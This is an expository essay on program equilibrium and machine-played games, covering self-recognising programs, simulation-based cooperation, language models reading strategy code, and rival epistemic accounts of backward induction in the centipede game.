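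### Programs as inputs

In Rubinstein's version of this model, two players move simultaneously in a game that they play once. Each uses a Turing machine, which receives a finite description of the opponent's machine and outputs an action. Rubinstein motivates the model with the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different action:

| | Player II: a | Player II: b |
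|---|---|---|
| Player I: a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player I: b | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If player II always holds out for its highest payoff, player I should play b. But if player II holds out only against opponents it considers weak, player I needs to know whether player II will consider it weak, and it can't learn that from the payoffs.

A player in this model is a rule for responding to other players' rules, but not every such rule can be a player. There are always more ways of assigning actions to opponents than there are opponents, so if every assignment counted as a player, the set of players would have to be larger than itself. Restricting players to algorithms avoids this contradiction because each algorithm has a finite description, and a machine can list them all.

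If a player's machine never halts, or halts with an output that is not an action, the player takes its default action. The choice of default action can determine whether there is a program that always gives a best response.

### What a machine can work out about its opponent

A machine that receives only its opponent's description can still check whether the opponent is a copy of itself. It can't do this by storing its own complete text, because the complete text would have to include the stored copy and would always be longer. Rubinstein's solution has four commands:

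1. Write this text on the tape: [the text of commands 2, 3 and 4].
2. Check that the opponent's program has four commands and that the last three match the text on the tape.
3. Check that the opponent's first command is to write that same text on the tape.
4. If both checks succeed, output C. Otherwise, output D.

The stored text leaves out command 1, but the machine can reconstruct it because command 1 is a fixed phrase followed by the stored text.

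Another standard result is that there is a universal machine, which takes the description of any machine and any input, and does whatever that machine would do with that input, including running for ever. These two results let a machine find out what its opponent will do against it. It goes through the list of all machines until it recognises its own description, then runs the opponent's program with that description as input. We call such a machine a simulator.

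A simulator gets no answer if the opponent's program never halts, and no machine can always tell in advance whether this will happen. If one could, an opponent could obtain its own description, run the predictor on it and do the opposite, halting if the prediction was "never halts" and looping forever if it was "halts", so the predictor would be wrong either way. A similar machine can contradict predictions about actions. It runs the other player's program on its own description, waits for the output and then chooses a different action from the one predicted.

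### Is there a program that always gives a best response?

In the Battle of the Sexes, player I has a program that is a best response to every program player II might use, if both players' default action is b. This program simulates player II's program and repeats its action. If player II's program halts, player I matches its action, which is the best response. If player II's program never halts, neither does the simulator, so both players take the default action b and still match.

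Simulating the opponent works even against an opponent designed to mismatch. That opponent runs the simulator, which runs the opponent, and so on, so neither program halts and both players play the default action, b. The same reasoning applies to any two-player game in which the default actions form a Nash equilibrium. If player I's default were a and player II's were b, the opponent would mismatch whether or not the programs halted.

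Rubinstein's example of a game with no such program gives player I three actions. Both players' default is b:

| | Player II: a | Player II: b |
|---|---|---|
| Player I: a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player I: b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player I: c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player I's best response is a if player II plays a, and c if player II plays b. Its default action, b, is never a best response, because a always gives it a higher payoff. So a program that always chose a best response for player I would have to halt against every opponent.

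Player II can defeat any candidate with a contrarian program. The contrarian runs player I's program on its own description, then plays b if the result is a, and a if the result is c. If it gets any other result, or none, it never halts. This is what happens to some natural candidates:

| Player I's program | Player I plays | Contrarian plays | Player I gets | Best response would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
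| Always play a | a | b | 1 | 2 |
| Always play c | c | a | 0 | 3 |
| Simulate, then give the best response | b (never halts) | b (never halts) | 0 | 2 |
| Simulate for a million steps, then play c if there is no answer | c | a | 0 | 3 |

The time limit in the last row doesn't help, because the contrarian runs player I's program to the end, taking more than a million steps to do so.

The last column holds player II's action fixed while player I's changes, but the contrarian would respond differently if player I submitted a different program. Player I can never get more than 1 against the contrarian, and "always play a" gets 1. That program is therefore a best response to the contrarian's program, although the action a is not a best response to the action that the contrarian takes.

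The contrarian also gives up some of its own payoff, getting 2 against "always play a" when it could have had 3. It is therefore natural to require best responses only against a narrower class of opponents. Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990) and David Canning's 1992 paper on rationality, computability and Nash equilibrium took up this kind of restriction.

Suppose the class contains only programs that halt against every opponent. Player I's simulator then always finishes its simulation and can give the best response. But the simulator is not in this class, since two simulators will run each other for ever. If both players want programs that give best responses to each other as well as to the whole class, the programs need to treat each other as exceptions. Each can recognise the other and play its part of a Nash equilibrium, such as (a, a) in the 3×2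 game, while simulating every other program. The players must settle on a particular pair of programs beforehand.

Rubinstein doubts that the missing universal best responder tells us much about bounded rationality. He expects simpler limits, on time, on the size of the machine and on the ability to compute and observe, to cause the more interesting difficulties. For a game played once he is probably right, since someone would have to build the contrarian on purpose. (In repeated games, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best response that a Turing machine can carry out, according to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996).)

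### Cooperation between exact copies

If the players choose their programs strategically, they can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Rubinstein compares three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" is not an algorithm, because when both players follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent would defect" requires a player to know how the opponent's intentions depend on the player's action. A machine can carry out the third, "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me", using the four commands above.

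Two such programs recognise each other and cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, even though defection is the better action in the underlying game whatever the opponent does. Theorists have found this program several times, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists four works that describe it, including an unpublished 1984 paper by R. P. McAfee, a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and Rubinstein's book.

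The fourth is Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the idea its usual name. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs that can read each other. Tennenholtz based it on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His programs have direct access to their own text, so they don't need Rubinstein's trick for recognising themselves. They also contain no loops, so they always halt and need no default action.

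Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain far more than mutual cooperation. Let v_i be the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i when i responds as well as possible:

v_i = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over player i's actions of u_i).

Program equilibria can then produce any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player i at least v_i. In the proof, all players submit the same text, which specifies each player's action (or randomisation) and how to punish each possible deviator. Each program compares the other programs with its own, one by one. At the first one that differs, it carries out the punishment for that player and stops. If they all match, it plays its assigned action or randomisation.

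In the Prisoner's Dilemma, v_i is 1, so programs can sustain average payoffs of 2 for player I and 3 for player II. They do this when player I's program cooperates with probability 7/8 and player II's with probability 5/8. The machine game with lexicographic preferences ruled out this pair of payoffs because players there preferred less memory when payoffs were equal.

Independent randomisation excludes some outcomes. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players might want to toss a coin between (a, a) and (b, b), which would give each an average of 1.5. But if they randomise independently and get equal payoffs, neither can average more than 0.75. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) solves this with a technique adapted from Ehud Kalai and colleagues. Each player picks a random bit and writes it into its program. The programs play a if the bits match and b if they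 differ. Neither player can bias the result, because the other's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### To deviate is to submit another program

A player considering a deviation in an ordinary game treats the other player's action as fixed. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul use this principle against a familiar argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that two players in identical positions will act alike, so if one cooperates, both will. They reply that the players act alike only if both do what the theory predicts. A player who departs from the prediction has no reason to think the other will too.

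In a program game, a player treats the opponent's program as fixed, but not the opponent's action. If player I replaces the copy-matching program with one that always defects, player II's program stays the same but now outputs "defect". Player I can predict this by reading the code, without assuming that the two players think alike. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that Tennenholtz's model does not require the programs to stay identical when one player changes its choice. The model needs only an instruction for what to do when they differ.

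In the three-move centipede game, code can replace guesses about moves that nobody observes. Suppose the players submit these programs:

- Player I's program goes across at both its moves if player II has submitted the agreed program. Otherwise, it goes down at once.
- Player II's program goes across if player I has submitted the agreed program. Otherwise, it goes down.

The game then reaches its end, where player I gets 2 and player II gets 4. If player I tried to get 3 by submitting a program that goes across and then down, player II's program would read it and go down at the second move, leaving player I with 0. Any other program gets player I at most 1, by going down immediately. If player II submits another program, player II gets 0. So neither player can gain by deviating.

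The programs carry out their punishments even if that hurts the punisher. If player I submitted a different program that also went across twice, player II's program would still go down and get 2 instead of 4. Program equilibrium is only a Nash equilibrium among programs, so it doesn't rule out empty threats. In Osborne's entry game, an incumbent can submit a program that fights any entrant, and the challenger's best response is to stay out. The threat is credible because of the assumption that nobody can replace a program after submitting it.

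When programs can read each other, the model determines what would happen if a player had submitted a different program. But it leaves open how to interpret an unexpected move by the submitted program, because the program's text rules that move out.

### Why the punishment stays in the code

In the machine game, players deleted punishing states they never used. Under exact matching, the opponent compares the whole text of the program, so deleting the punishing instruction would itself trigger punishment. An instruction that never runs can therefore be worth keeping, even if checking the opponent's program takes time.

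Fortnow's model allows arbitrary Turing machines and multiplies a player's payoff by δ^t if its program runs for t steps, where δ is slightly below 1. He suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps would reduce the payoff by about 0.1%. A player whose program never halts gets 0, which removes the need for a default action.

His programs also punish differently from Tennenholtz's. If the opponent's program is not the expected one, they run it to find its action, then choose the reply that is worst for the opponent. This can be harsher than a punishment chosen without knowing the opponent's action. In matching pennies, for example, it lets the punisher win every time instead of only half the time.

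Even a tiny payoff penalty for computation eliminates some equilibria, as one for memory did for automata. In one of Fortnow's examples, player I can get at most 1, and one of its actions guarantees that payoff whatever player II does. A program that takes this action immediately does better than any program that first reads player II's code, so an equilibrium that relies on player I checking that code fails, however fast the check is.

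### Near-copies and simulation

Exact matching is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, gives two examples in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Both players defect if one program contains an extra space, or if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other writes "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect". Players who write their programs separately would probably fail to cooperate, though each pair of identical programs is an equilibrium.

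Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out this weakness, because it only requires that neither player can gain by changing its program while the other's stays fixed. Oesterheld acknowledges that "robust" has no formal definition here. He and others use it to mean roughly that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written.

A simulator does respond to behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could run the opponent's program against itself and copy the result. The trouble is that two of these programs would simulate each other for ever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change: the program cooperates outright with some small probability ε, and simulates the opponent only if it doesn't. (Another repair, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), uses programs that search for proofs about each other.)

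When two of Oesterheld's programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may run another simulation, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies that action, so both players cooperate with certainty. If ε, the probability of cooperating outright, is 0.05, a chain contains 20 runs on average. The two programs don't need to have the same code or the same ε.

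To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose player I uses Oesterheld's program and player II's program cooperates against it with probability y. Player I cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y. With the usual payoffs, player II's average is

1 − y + 3[ε + (1 − ε)y] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y.

Player II's expected payoff increases with y as long as ε is below 2/3, so player II does best by always cooperating, which gives it a payoff of 3. If it always defects, it gets only 1.15 when ε is 0.05.

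Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit for tat's cooperation in the first round, and copying the simulated opponent corresponds to copying the opponent's previous move. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players have no reason to defect if the discount factor is at least 1/3, and 1 − ε plays the role of the discount factor in the program game. A program can't detect whether it is being simulated, so player II can't write one that cooperates in the simulation and then defects in the real game.

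Oesterheld's program and an exact matcher almost always defect against each other, because the matcher defects against any program whose text differs from its own. With three players, a program that simulates both opponents may never halt. If ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent would stop this growth, but it can leave a program without the information it needs to punish the right player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from either of them to the other. If both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

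If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11, and taking 3 away still leaves it with 8, which is more than 6. The punishment works only if player 3 defects as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 might be punishing an earlier defection by player 3. If player 1 then took 3 from player 2, player 3 would end up with 11 despite having defected first.

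Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game each program simulates, and each simulated program starts from an earlier round. The simulations therefore end, and player 1 can see who defected first. With shared randomness, simulation-based programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimum. Without it, they can still sustain cooperation in this example, but Cooper and colleagues proved that in some games they cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. It is not known exactly which outcomes they can sustain without shared randomness.

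### Language models as readers

Understanding an unfamiliar program is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Large language models have since made it possible to test what happens when players can interpret code they did not agree on beforehand.

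Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the strategies' names and comments, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

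In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. A program could read its opponent's code while it ran, and after each ten-round game the agents could see the code their opponent had used and write new programs. The programs relied on reading code mostly in the first game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple rules similar to tit for tat, which respond to past moves. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence for program equilibrium, since repetition alone could explain it.

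Language models can also search for best responses. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a model read an opponent's code, write a program to play against it, and revise that program using the resulting payoffs and error reports. The method succeeded in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Rubinstein's impossibility result still applies, though. The contrarian's action can change even when its code is fixed, so any program the model wrote for the 3×2 game would fail to give a best response to that action.

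Glass replaced programs with short texts in ordinary English. In each round, one player either shares a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' texts and decides what the text of the player with the money implies. Of nine strategies, the highest-scoring one shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Rubinstein rejected essentially this rule because it allows two outcomes when both players use it; in that case, the language model chose sharing. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping the money came last, but the ranking depends on which strategies take part.

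Real players often know something about each other's programs without being able to read them in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be using. If the distribution always identifies the opponent's program, the result is Tennenholtz's model. If it is the same whatever the opponent submits, a deviation can't change the opponent's action, and the model reduces to the ordinary game. In the paper's experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information about the opponent increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

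## What a player would do at a point never reached

Player II in the centipede game may observe a move that player I's program rules out, even if player II can read that program. The modeller then has to decide what the rest of the program's instructions mean. For example, player I's instruction to go down at the third move stands for the sentence "if play reached the third move, player I would go down". Much of the dispute about backward induction is about how to read such sentences.

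### Three readings of one instruction

Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, distinguishes three things a theorist could mean by saying that a player "plays" an action at a point the game never reaches:

- The player has a plan. Before the game, player I decided to go down if it ever got to the third move.
- The other players have a belief. Player II thinks that player I would go down there, which is how Rubinstein proposed to read the instruction.
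- There is a fact about what the player would do. If the player is a machine, this is a fact about its program or its dispositions.

Player I's plan for a point never reached, player II's belief about what player I would do there, and what player I would actually do there can differ. Player I may sincerely plan to go down at both its moves, while player II, if it saw player I go across once, might expect it to go across again. A player I that had somehow gone across at the first move might also no longer follow its plan, so its actual move could differ from the plan even if player II's belief did not. Standard equilibrium theory uses a single entry in the strategy for all three.

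The factual reading also needs a rule for deciding whether such a sentence is true. Under the usual rule, which comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the possible world (or worlds) most similar to the actual one among those where A holds.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players in a game of perfect information have common knowledge of rationality, play follows the backward-induction path. Rationality is common knowledge if everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The definitions below follow *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022).

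Aumann's model contains a set of worlds, which theorists usually call states ("world" avoids confusion with the states of an automaton). Each world specifies a complete strategy for every player, including what the player would do at points never reached. A player can tell some worlds apart but not others, and knows something if it is true in every world they can't distinguish from the actual one. Players always know their own strategies. The game must have no relevant ties, so that backward induction gives a single answer.

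Player i is irrational at a point v if there is another strategy t that i knows would do better from there, that is, if i knows that

u_i^v(t, s_−i) > u_i^v(s_i, s_−i),

where u_i^v is the payoff that player i would get if play started at v. This is lenient in one way, since a player who is merely unsure which strategy is better counts as rational. But it is strict in another. It applies at every point where the player might have to move, including points that the player knows play will not reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality.

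In the three-move centipede, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose player I's instruction for the third move were "across". Player I knows its own strategy, so it would know that "down" gives it 3 from there instead of 2. That would be irrational, so the instruction must be "down".
2. Player II knows this, because everyone knows whatever is common knowledge. It therefore knows that from the second move "across" would bring 1 and "down" would bring 2, so its instruction must be "down".
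3. Player I knows this in turn. It compares 0 from going across with 1 from going down, and goes down.

The assumptions are consistent, because a model with a single world in which everyone has the backward-induction strategy satisfies them. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* also verifies the proof line by line using Coq, a computer proof assistant.

The second step is the contentious one. It assesses player II's instruction using what player II knows when player I has gone down at once. If player II actually had to move, it would have just seen player I do something that the assumptions exclude, yet in the proof its knowledge about the third move stays the same.

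Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, showed that a weaker assumption is enough. Players need to know only that others are rational at later points, not at earlier ones. Player II may therefore regard the first move as a blunder, provided it knows that the third will not be one. But their result is for games in "agent form", where a separate player makes each move. In those games it is natural to think that a blunder at the first move is no evidence about the third, since a different player makes it. In the centipede the same player makes both moves, and the question is whether one is evidence about the other.

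### Binmore's objection and Aumann's answer

Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises, but objects that Aumann reaches it without referring to what player I believes would happen if it went across. If player I thinks player II would then go across too with probability above 1/3, going down is not its best move.

Aumann insisted that his theorem does not cover what players would do if play left the backward-induction path. Binmore replies that the theorem then cannot establish that staying on the path is rational, because that depends on how the other players would respond to the irrationality that a deviation reveals. He also doubts that further formal work will help, because he thinks theorists in this literature choose the wrong models but rarely make mistakes in analysing them.

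In reply, Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proved a second theorem, which does not require anyone to be rational at unreached points. It assumes common knowledge only of material rationality, which means that players choose rationally wherever play actually goes. This is enough for the centipede:

1. Suppose play reached the third move. Player I, being rational, would go down there, and player II knew that it would. So player II went across at the second move knowing that this would bring it 1 instead of 2. That is irrational, so play never reaches the third move.
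2. Suppose play reached the second move. Player II would then go down, and player I knew that it would. So player I chose 0 over 1. That is irrational too, so play never reaches the second move.

As Aumann points out, this argument works from what happened before a given point, and he needs no "would" or "were" to state it.

It succeeds in the centipede because the better alternative at each step is to go down, which ends the game at once with a known payoff, so nobody has to work out how the other player would respond. Without that feature, material rationality is too weak to guarantee the backward-induction outcome. Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, discusses a game in which Alice can end play, which gives both players 2, or let Bob choose between 1 each and 3 each. By backward induction, Alice should let Bob choose. But suppose it is common knowledge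 that Alice ends the game and that Bob would have chosen 1 each. Bob never moves, so he does nothing irrational, and Alice prefers the 2 she gets to the 1 she would have got.

Even in the centipede, the second theorem doesn't determine player II's instruction for the second move. It requires only that player I does not know that player II would go across. If player I maximises its average payoff, it must assign a probability of at most 1/3 to player II going across, and Binmore's preferred equilibrium meets this condition. So Aumann has shown that player I's opening move is the same however one reads the counterfactual, but Binmore is still right that the reason for the move depends on the reading.

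The theorem also depends on when the modeller assesses a player's knowledge. Aumann demonstrates this with a model that has three worlds (the payoffs here are those of the three-move centipede above, which rank the outcomes in the same order as his):

| World | Player I's strategy | Player II's strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | across, then down | across | play ends at the third move: 3, 1 |
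| β | down, then across | across | play ends at the first move: 1, 0 |
| γ | down, then across | down | play ends at the first move: 1, 0 |

At the start, player II cannot tell α from β, and player I cannot tell β from γ. In α, player II would do better by going down. In β, player I's unused instruction for the third move is "across", so player II would get 4 by going across. Player II therefore does not know before the game that going down is better, and judged by that knowledge it is rational in all three worlds, even though play reaches the third move in α. The result changes if the modeller judges player II by what it knows when it has to choose. By then it has seen player I go across, which happens only in α, so it knows that going across will bring it 1. Aumann therefore uses this later knowledge in his second theorem.

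### What "if play got there" holds fixed

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, the abstract of a talk, Halpern recalls a round table on backward induction at a 1998 conference. Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Both apparently used the same definitions, and both proofs were correct.

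Stalnaker (1996) says in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that a player deciding what to do has to consider situations that it knows will never come about, and how other players' actions in those situations might change its own beliefs. Stalnaker (1998) adds in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's initial beliefs and its policy for revising them after a surprise.

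In a paper with the same title as the talk, first published in 2001, Halpern traced the disagreement to two readings of the sentence "if the player were to reach v, it would be rational at v". Aumann keeps the player's knowledge as it is in the actual world and changes only the point where play starts. Stalnaker moves to the nearest world in which play reaches v and asks whether the player is rational there, given what it knows in that world. Halpern represents this move with a function f(ω, v), which returns the world nearest to ω in which play reaches v. Adding this function lets a single model accommodate both theorems.

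A model with five worlds brings out the difference in the centipede:

| World | What happens | II's instruction, second move | I's instruction, third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | down | across | down |
| B | down | down | down |
| C | across, across, down | across | down |
| D | across, across, across | across | across |
| E | across, down | down | down |

Player I cannot tell A from B, and player II cannot tell C from D. Otherwise both players know which world they are in. Suppose the actual world is A.

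On Aumann's reading, player II is irrational in world A. It knows it is in A, and so knows that player I's instruction for the third move is "down". Going across at the second move would give it 1 instead of 2, so common knowledge of rationality rules out A.

On Stalnaker's reading, the modeller first finds the nearest world to A in which player II gets to move, say C. In C, player II cannot rule out D, where player I also goes across at the third move and player II gets 4. Player II therefore does not know that going down is better, so going across is rational. Player I is rational at the third move in C, where it takes 3 over 2, and at the first move in A, because for all it knows the world is B and going across would bring it 0. If the nearest world to B in which player II moves is E, everyone is rational in B too. Common knowledge of substantive rationality therefore holds in A and B,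 although player II's instruction in A differs from the one backward induction gives.

On the way from A to C, player II loses its knowledge that player I is rational. If the players maximise average payoffs, the model still works as long as player I gives A a probability of at most 1/3 and player II, in C, gives D a probability of at least 1/3. In both readings player I goes down at the first move, as Aumann's second theorem requires, but the readings differ on what would have happened if player I had not.

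With Halpern's function, though, the modeller has to specify which world is nearest. If the modeller had made E the nearest world to A, player II would have gone down. Bonanno objects to the Stalnaker–Lewis account in general on the same grounds, asking what makes a world with one action more similar to the actual world than a world with another, if either action could be rational at an unreached point.

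### Surprises that change what a player believes

The opening move can change once players have beliefs, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. Player II expects player I to go down at once. If player I goes across instead, a cautious player II would take this as a single malfunction and go down, while a trusting player II would take it as a sign that player I always goes across, and would go across too.

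Suppose player I correctly believes that player II is trusting. Player I goes across, player II goes across, and player I goes down and collects 3, while player II gets 1. Player II had expected player I to go down at the start because it wrongly thought player I took it for a cautious player. Both players do what is best given their beliefs, and at the start both correctly believe that both are rational, that both believe this, and so on.

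Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, shows that true common belief in rationality before the game does not imply backward induction. Backward induction does follow if the beliefs players hold during play meet an additional condition, which Clausing calls "forward belief".

The standard principle of belief revision does not settle which version of player II is reasonable. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, state the principle as keeping as many of one's old beliefs as the new information allows. If some of the worlds that a player considered possible are compatible with the new information, the player should keep exactly those. But player II considered possible only worlds in which player I went down. None of them is left after "across", and the principle doesn't specify which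 worlds should replace them.

Other theorists have therefore proposed rules for what a player should believe after a surprise. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) use "strong belief", which a player keeps until its observations contradict it. Suppose player II strongly believes that player I is rational, and player I goes across at the first move. A rational player I could have done this hoping that player II would go across too, but it would then go down at the third move, where it gets 3 rather than 2. So player II keeps its belief, expects player I to go down at the third move, and goes down at the second. If player I can foresee this, it goes down at the first move.

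In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea 2004), a surprised player revises its beliefs about the opponent's preferences as little as possible and keeps its belief that the opponent is choosing optimally. In the centipede, player II could explain "across" by supposing that player I prefers the outcome (0, 2) to (1, 0). That explanation doesn't change player I's ranking of the last two outcomes, so player II still expects "down" at the third move. Supposing that player I wanted player II to get 4 would be a larger revision than necessary.

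Both rules lead back to backward induction, for different reasons, but neither follows from rationality alone, so player II can conclude that player I is broken without making a logical error. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, takes a middle position, holding that only Stalnaker's framework is rich enough to express what players would believe in situations that do not arise, but questioning Stalnaker's counterexample to Aumann because the belief revision in it is implausible. This objection may be fair for human players, but which revisions are plausible for a machine depends on how machines of that kind go wrong.

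### Reasoning from a false supposition

Samet places the problem one step earlier, in assigning complete strategies to worlds. In a world where Alice ends the game, Bob chooses nothing, so nothing that happens there makes it true that he would have chosen 1 each; the modeller has just stipulated it. Such a model therefore cannot represent the obvious explanation of Alice's move, that she thinks Bob would act irrationally.

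In Samet's own models, a world contains only the moves that players actually make. Each player also has a rule that gives, for any supposition, what the player thinks it would know if the supposition were true. Under a supposition, the player must regard it as possible, and if the player already did, its knowledge must stay the same. The players' strategies follow from their hypotheses about what they would do at each point.

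Common knowledge of rationality is not enough for backward induction in these models, because a player's rationality depends only on what it does at points that play reaches. It is still not enough if everyone also knows that each player supposes it would be rational wherever it had to move, because player I may know that player II thinks this of itself and still suppose that player II would behave irrationally if it got a turn.

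Samet's condition instead nests one supposition inside another. In the centipede, player I must suppose that if play reached the second move, player II would act rationally there and would suppose that player I would act rationally at the third. Samet proved that this kind of condition, which he calls common hypothesis of node rationality, always produces the backward-induction path. He also proved that under the same condition, the players suppose that if play ever left that path, not all of them would be rational. Binmore's observation that a deviation reveals irrationality is thus a theorem in a model that supports backward induction. Samet does not explain why player II, having just seen player I act irrationally, should suppose that player I will act rationally next time.

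Halpern replied in 1999 that ordinary logics of knowledge and counterfactuals can express Samet's hypothetical knowledge, but only with extra assumptions about how knowledge and counterfactuals interact. He considered those assumptions unreasonable in general. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) uses a related condition: each player believes that if they switched strategies, everyone else would still be rational. The condition does not cover the player who switches, whose own rationality would be in question.

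The game theorist Reinhard Selten and Ulrike Leopold had taken a different approach in a 1982 paper on subjunctive conditionals in decision and game theory. They interpreted such sentences using a theory with adjustable parameters. To suppose that something else had happened is to change the value of a parameter and then apply the theory as before. Economists do much the same when they ask what would happen if a tax were higher, and the method avoids any general comparison of possible worlds. It is difficult to apply to the centipede game because a modeller could produce the move "across" by changing different parameters, such as the action that player I takes at the first move or the rule that determines all its actions. Changing the rule may also change the third move, whereas changing only the first action does not.

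### Knowledge that survives any evidence

Binmore eventually conceded, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem*, that Aumann's claim is justified if "knowledge" has a suitable meaning. For the claim to hold in the centipede, player II must go on treating player I as rational at the third move, whatever player I did at the first. Knowledge of this kind is a commitment to a certain picture of the game, much like a player's commitment to the rules, and evidence does not change it.

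This removes the objection to step 2 of Aumann's proof, but it does so by assuming the answer, and it makes common knowledge of rationality a much stronger condition than the phrase suggests. Few people are so sure an opponent is rational that they would stay just as sure after watching the opponent do something irrational. Player II also still has to explain the "across" it observed, and can use only explanations that have no bearing on the third move.

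### Describing only what happens

Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, avoids the question of what a player would do at a point never reached. In his models, a world specifies only the actual course of play, and players have beliefs only at the points they actually reach. A player holds these beliefs before it has decided what to do. In the centipede game, player I might begin by believing "if I go down, I get 1" and "if I go across, player II will go down and I get 0". Since player I has not yet chosen, neither supposition is contrary to fact, so the model needs no nearest worlds or rules for surprises. A player is irrational only if it believes that some other action is certain to give it a higher payoff.

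Bonanno proved that players follow the path of a Nash equilibrium if every player who moves is rational, has no false beliefs, and is certain about what would follow each of its actions. To get the backward-induction path, he also assumes that the first player believes these conditions would hold for whoever moves next, that the next player would believe the same about the one after, and so on. The result also covers games with ties, which Aumann's theorem leaves out.

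Two examples in Bonanno's 2021 paper support the view that theorists do not need facts about unreached points. In the first, player 1 can end the game or continue to a stage in which both players move simultaneously. A theorist using backward induction solves that stage on its own and concludes that player 2 would choose action e. A theorist using forward induction considers what a rational player 1 could have hoped for by continuing, and concludes that player 2 would choose action f. Player 1 ends the game on both accounts, so observing rational players could not show which is right.

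In the second example, players 1 and 2 both continue, and player 3 would choose between L and R only if one of them did not. Player 1 continues because it expects L, and player 2 continues because it expects R. One of them must be wrong, but neither finds out because player 3 never moves. Player 3 does best when both continue, so if asked which it would choose, it would refuse to answer. No Nash equilibrium produces this play, because players 1 and 2 would both have to be responding to the same strategy for player 3. Bonanno asks what anyone would gain by settling what player 3 would really do.

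A theory that only predicts the moves of ideally rational players may not need to specify what they would do at points never reached. But player I's belief that player II would respond to "across" by going down needs an explanation, and Bonanno's models take it as given. If player I goes down, player II never has to respond to "across", so the requirement that beliefs be true does not constrain this belief. Bonanno considers the reply that one might want to know what would happen after a mistake, and asks why a theory of rational play should allow for mistakes. That question is reasonable for perfect reasoners but less so for machines, since players were modelled as machines partly to represent the particular ways in which they go wrong.

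### What a program settles

If player I is an explicit program, some of this is easier. Anyone who has the code can find the instruction for the third move by putting the machine in the relevant state and reading off the action, without relying on player I's intentions or player II's opinion of them.

But this tells us what the code outputs in that state, while player II needs to know what player I will do after going across at the first move, which a correctly working machine does not do. (Reasoning about that logical counterfactual is a separate problem.) Aumann's reading in effect assumes that the code is intact when play gets there. On Stalnaker's reading, the code may be different in the nearest world where play gets there.

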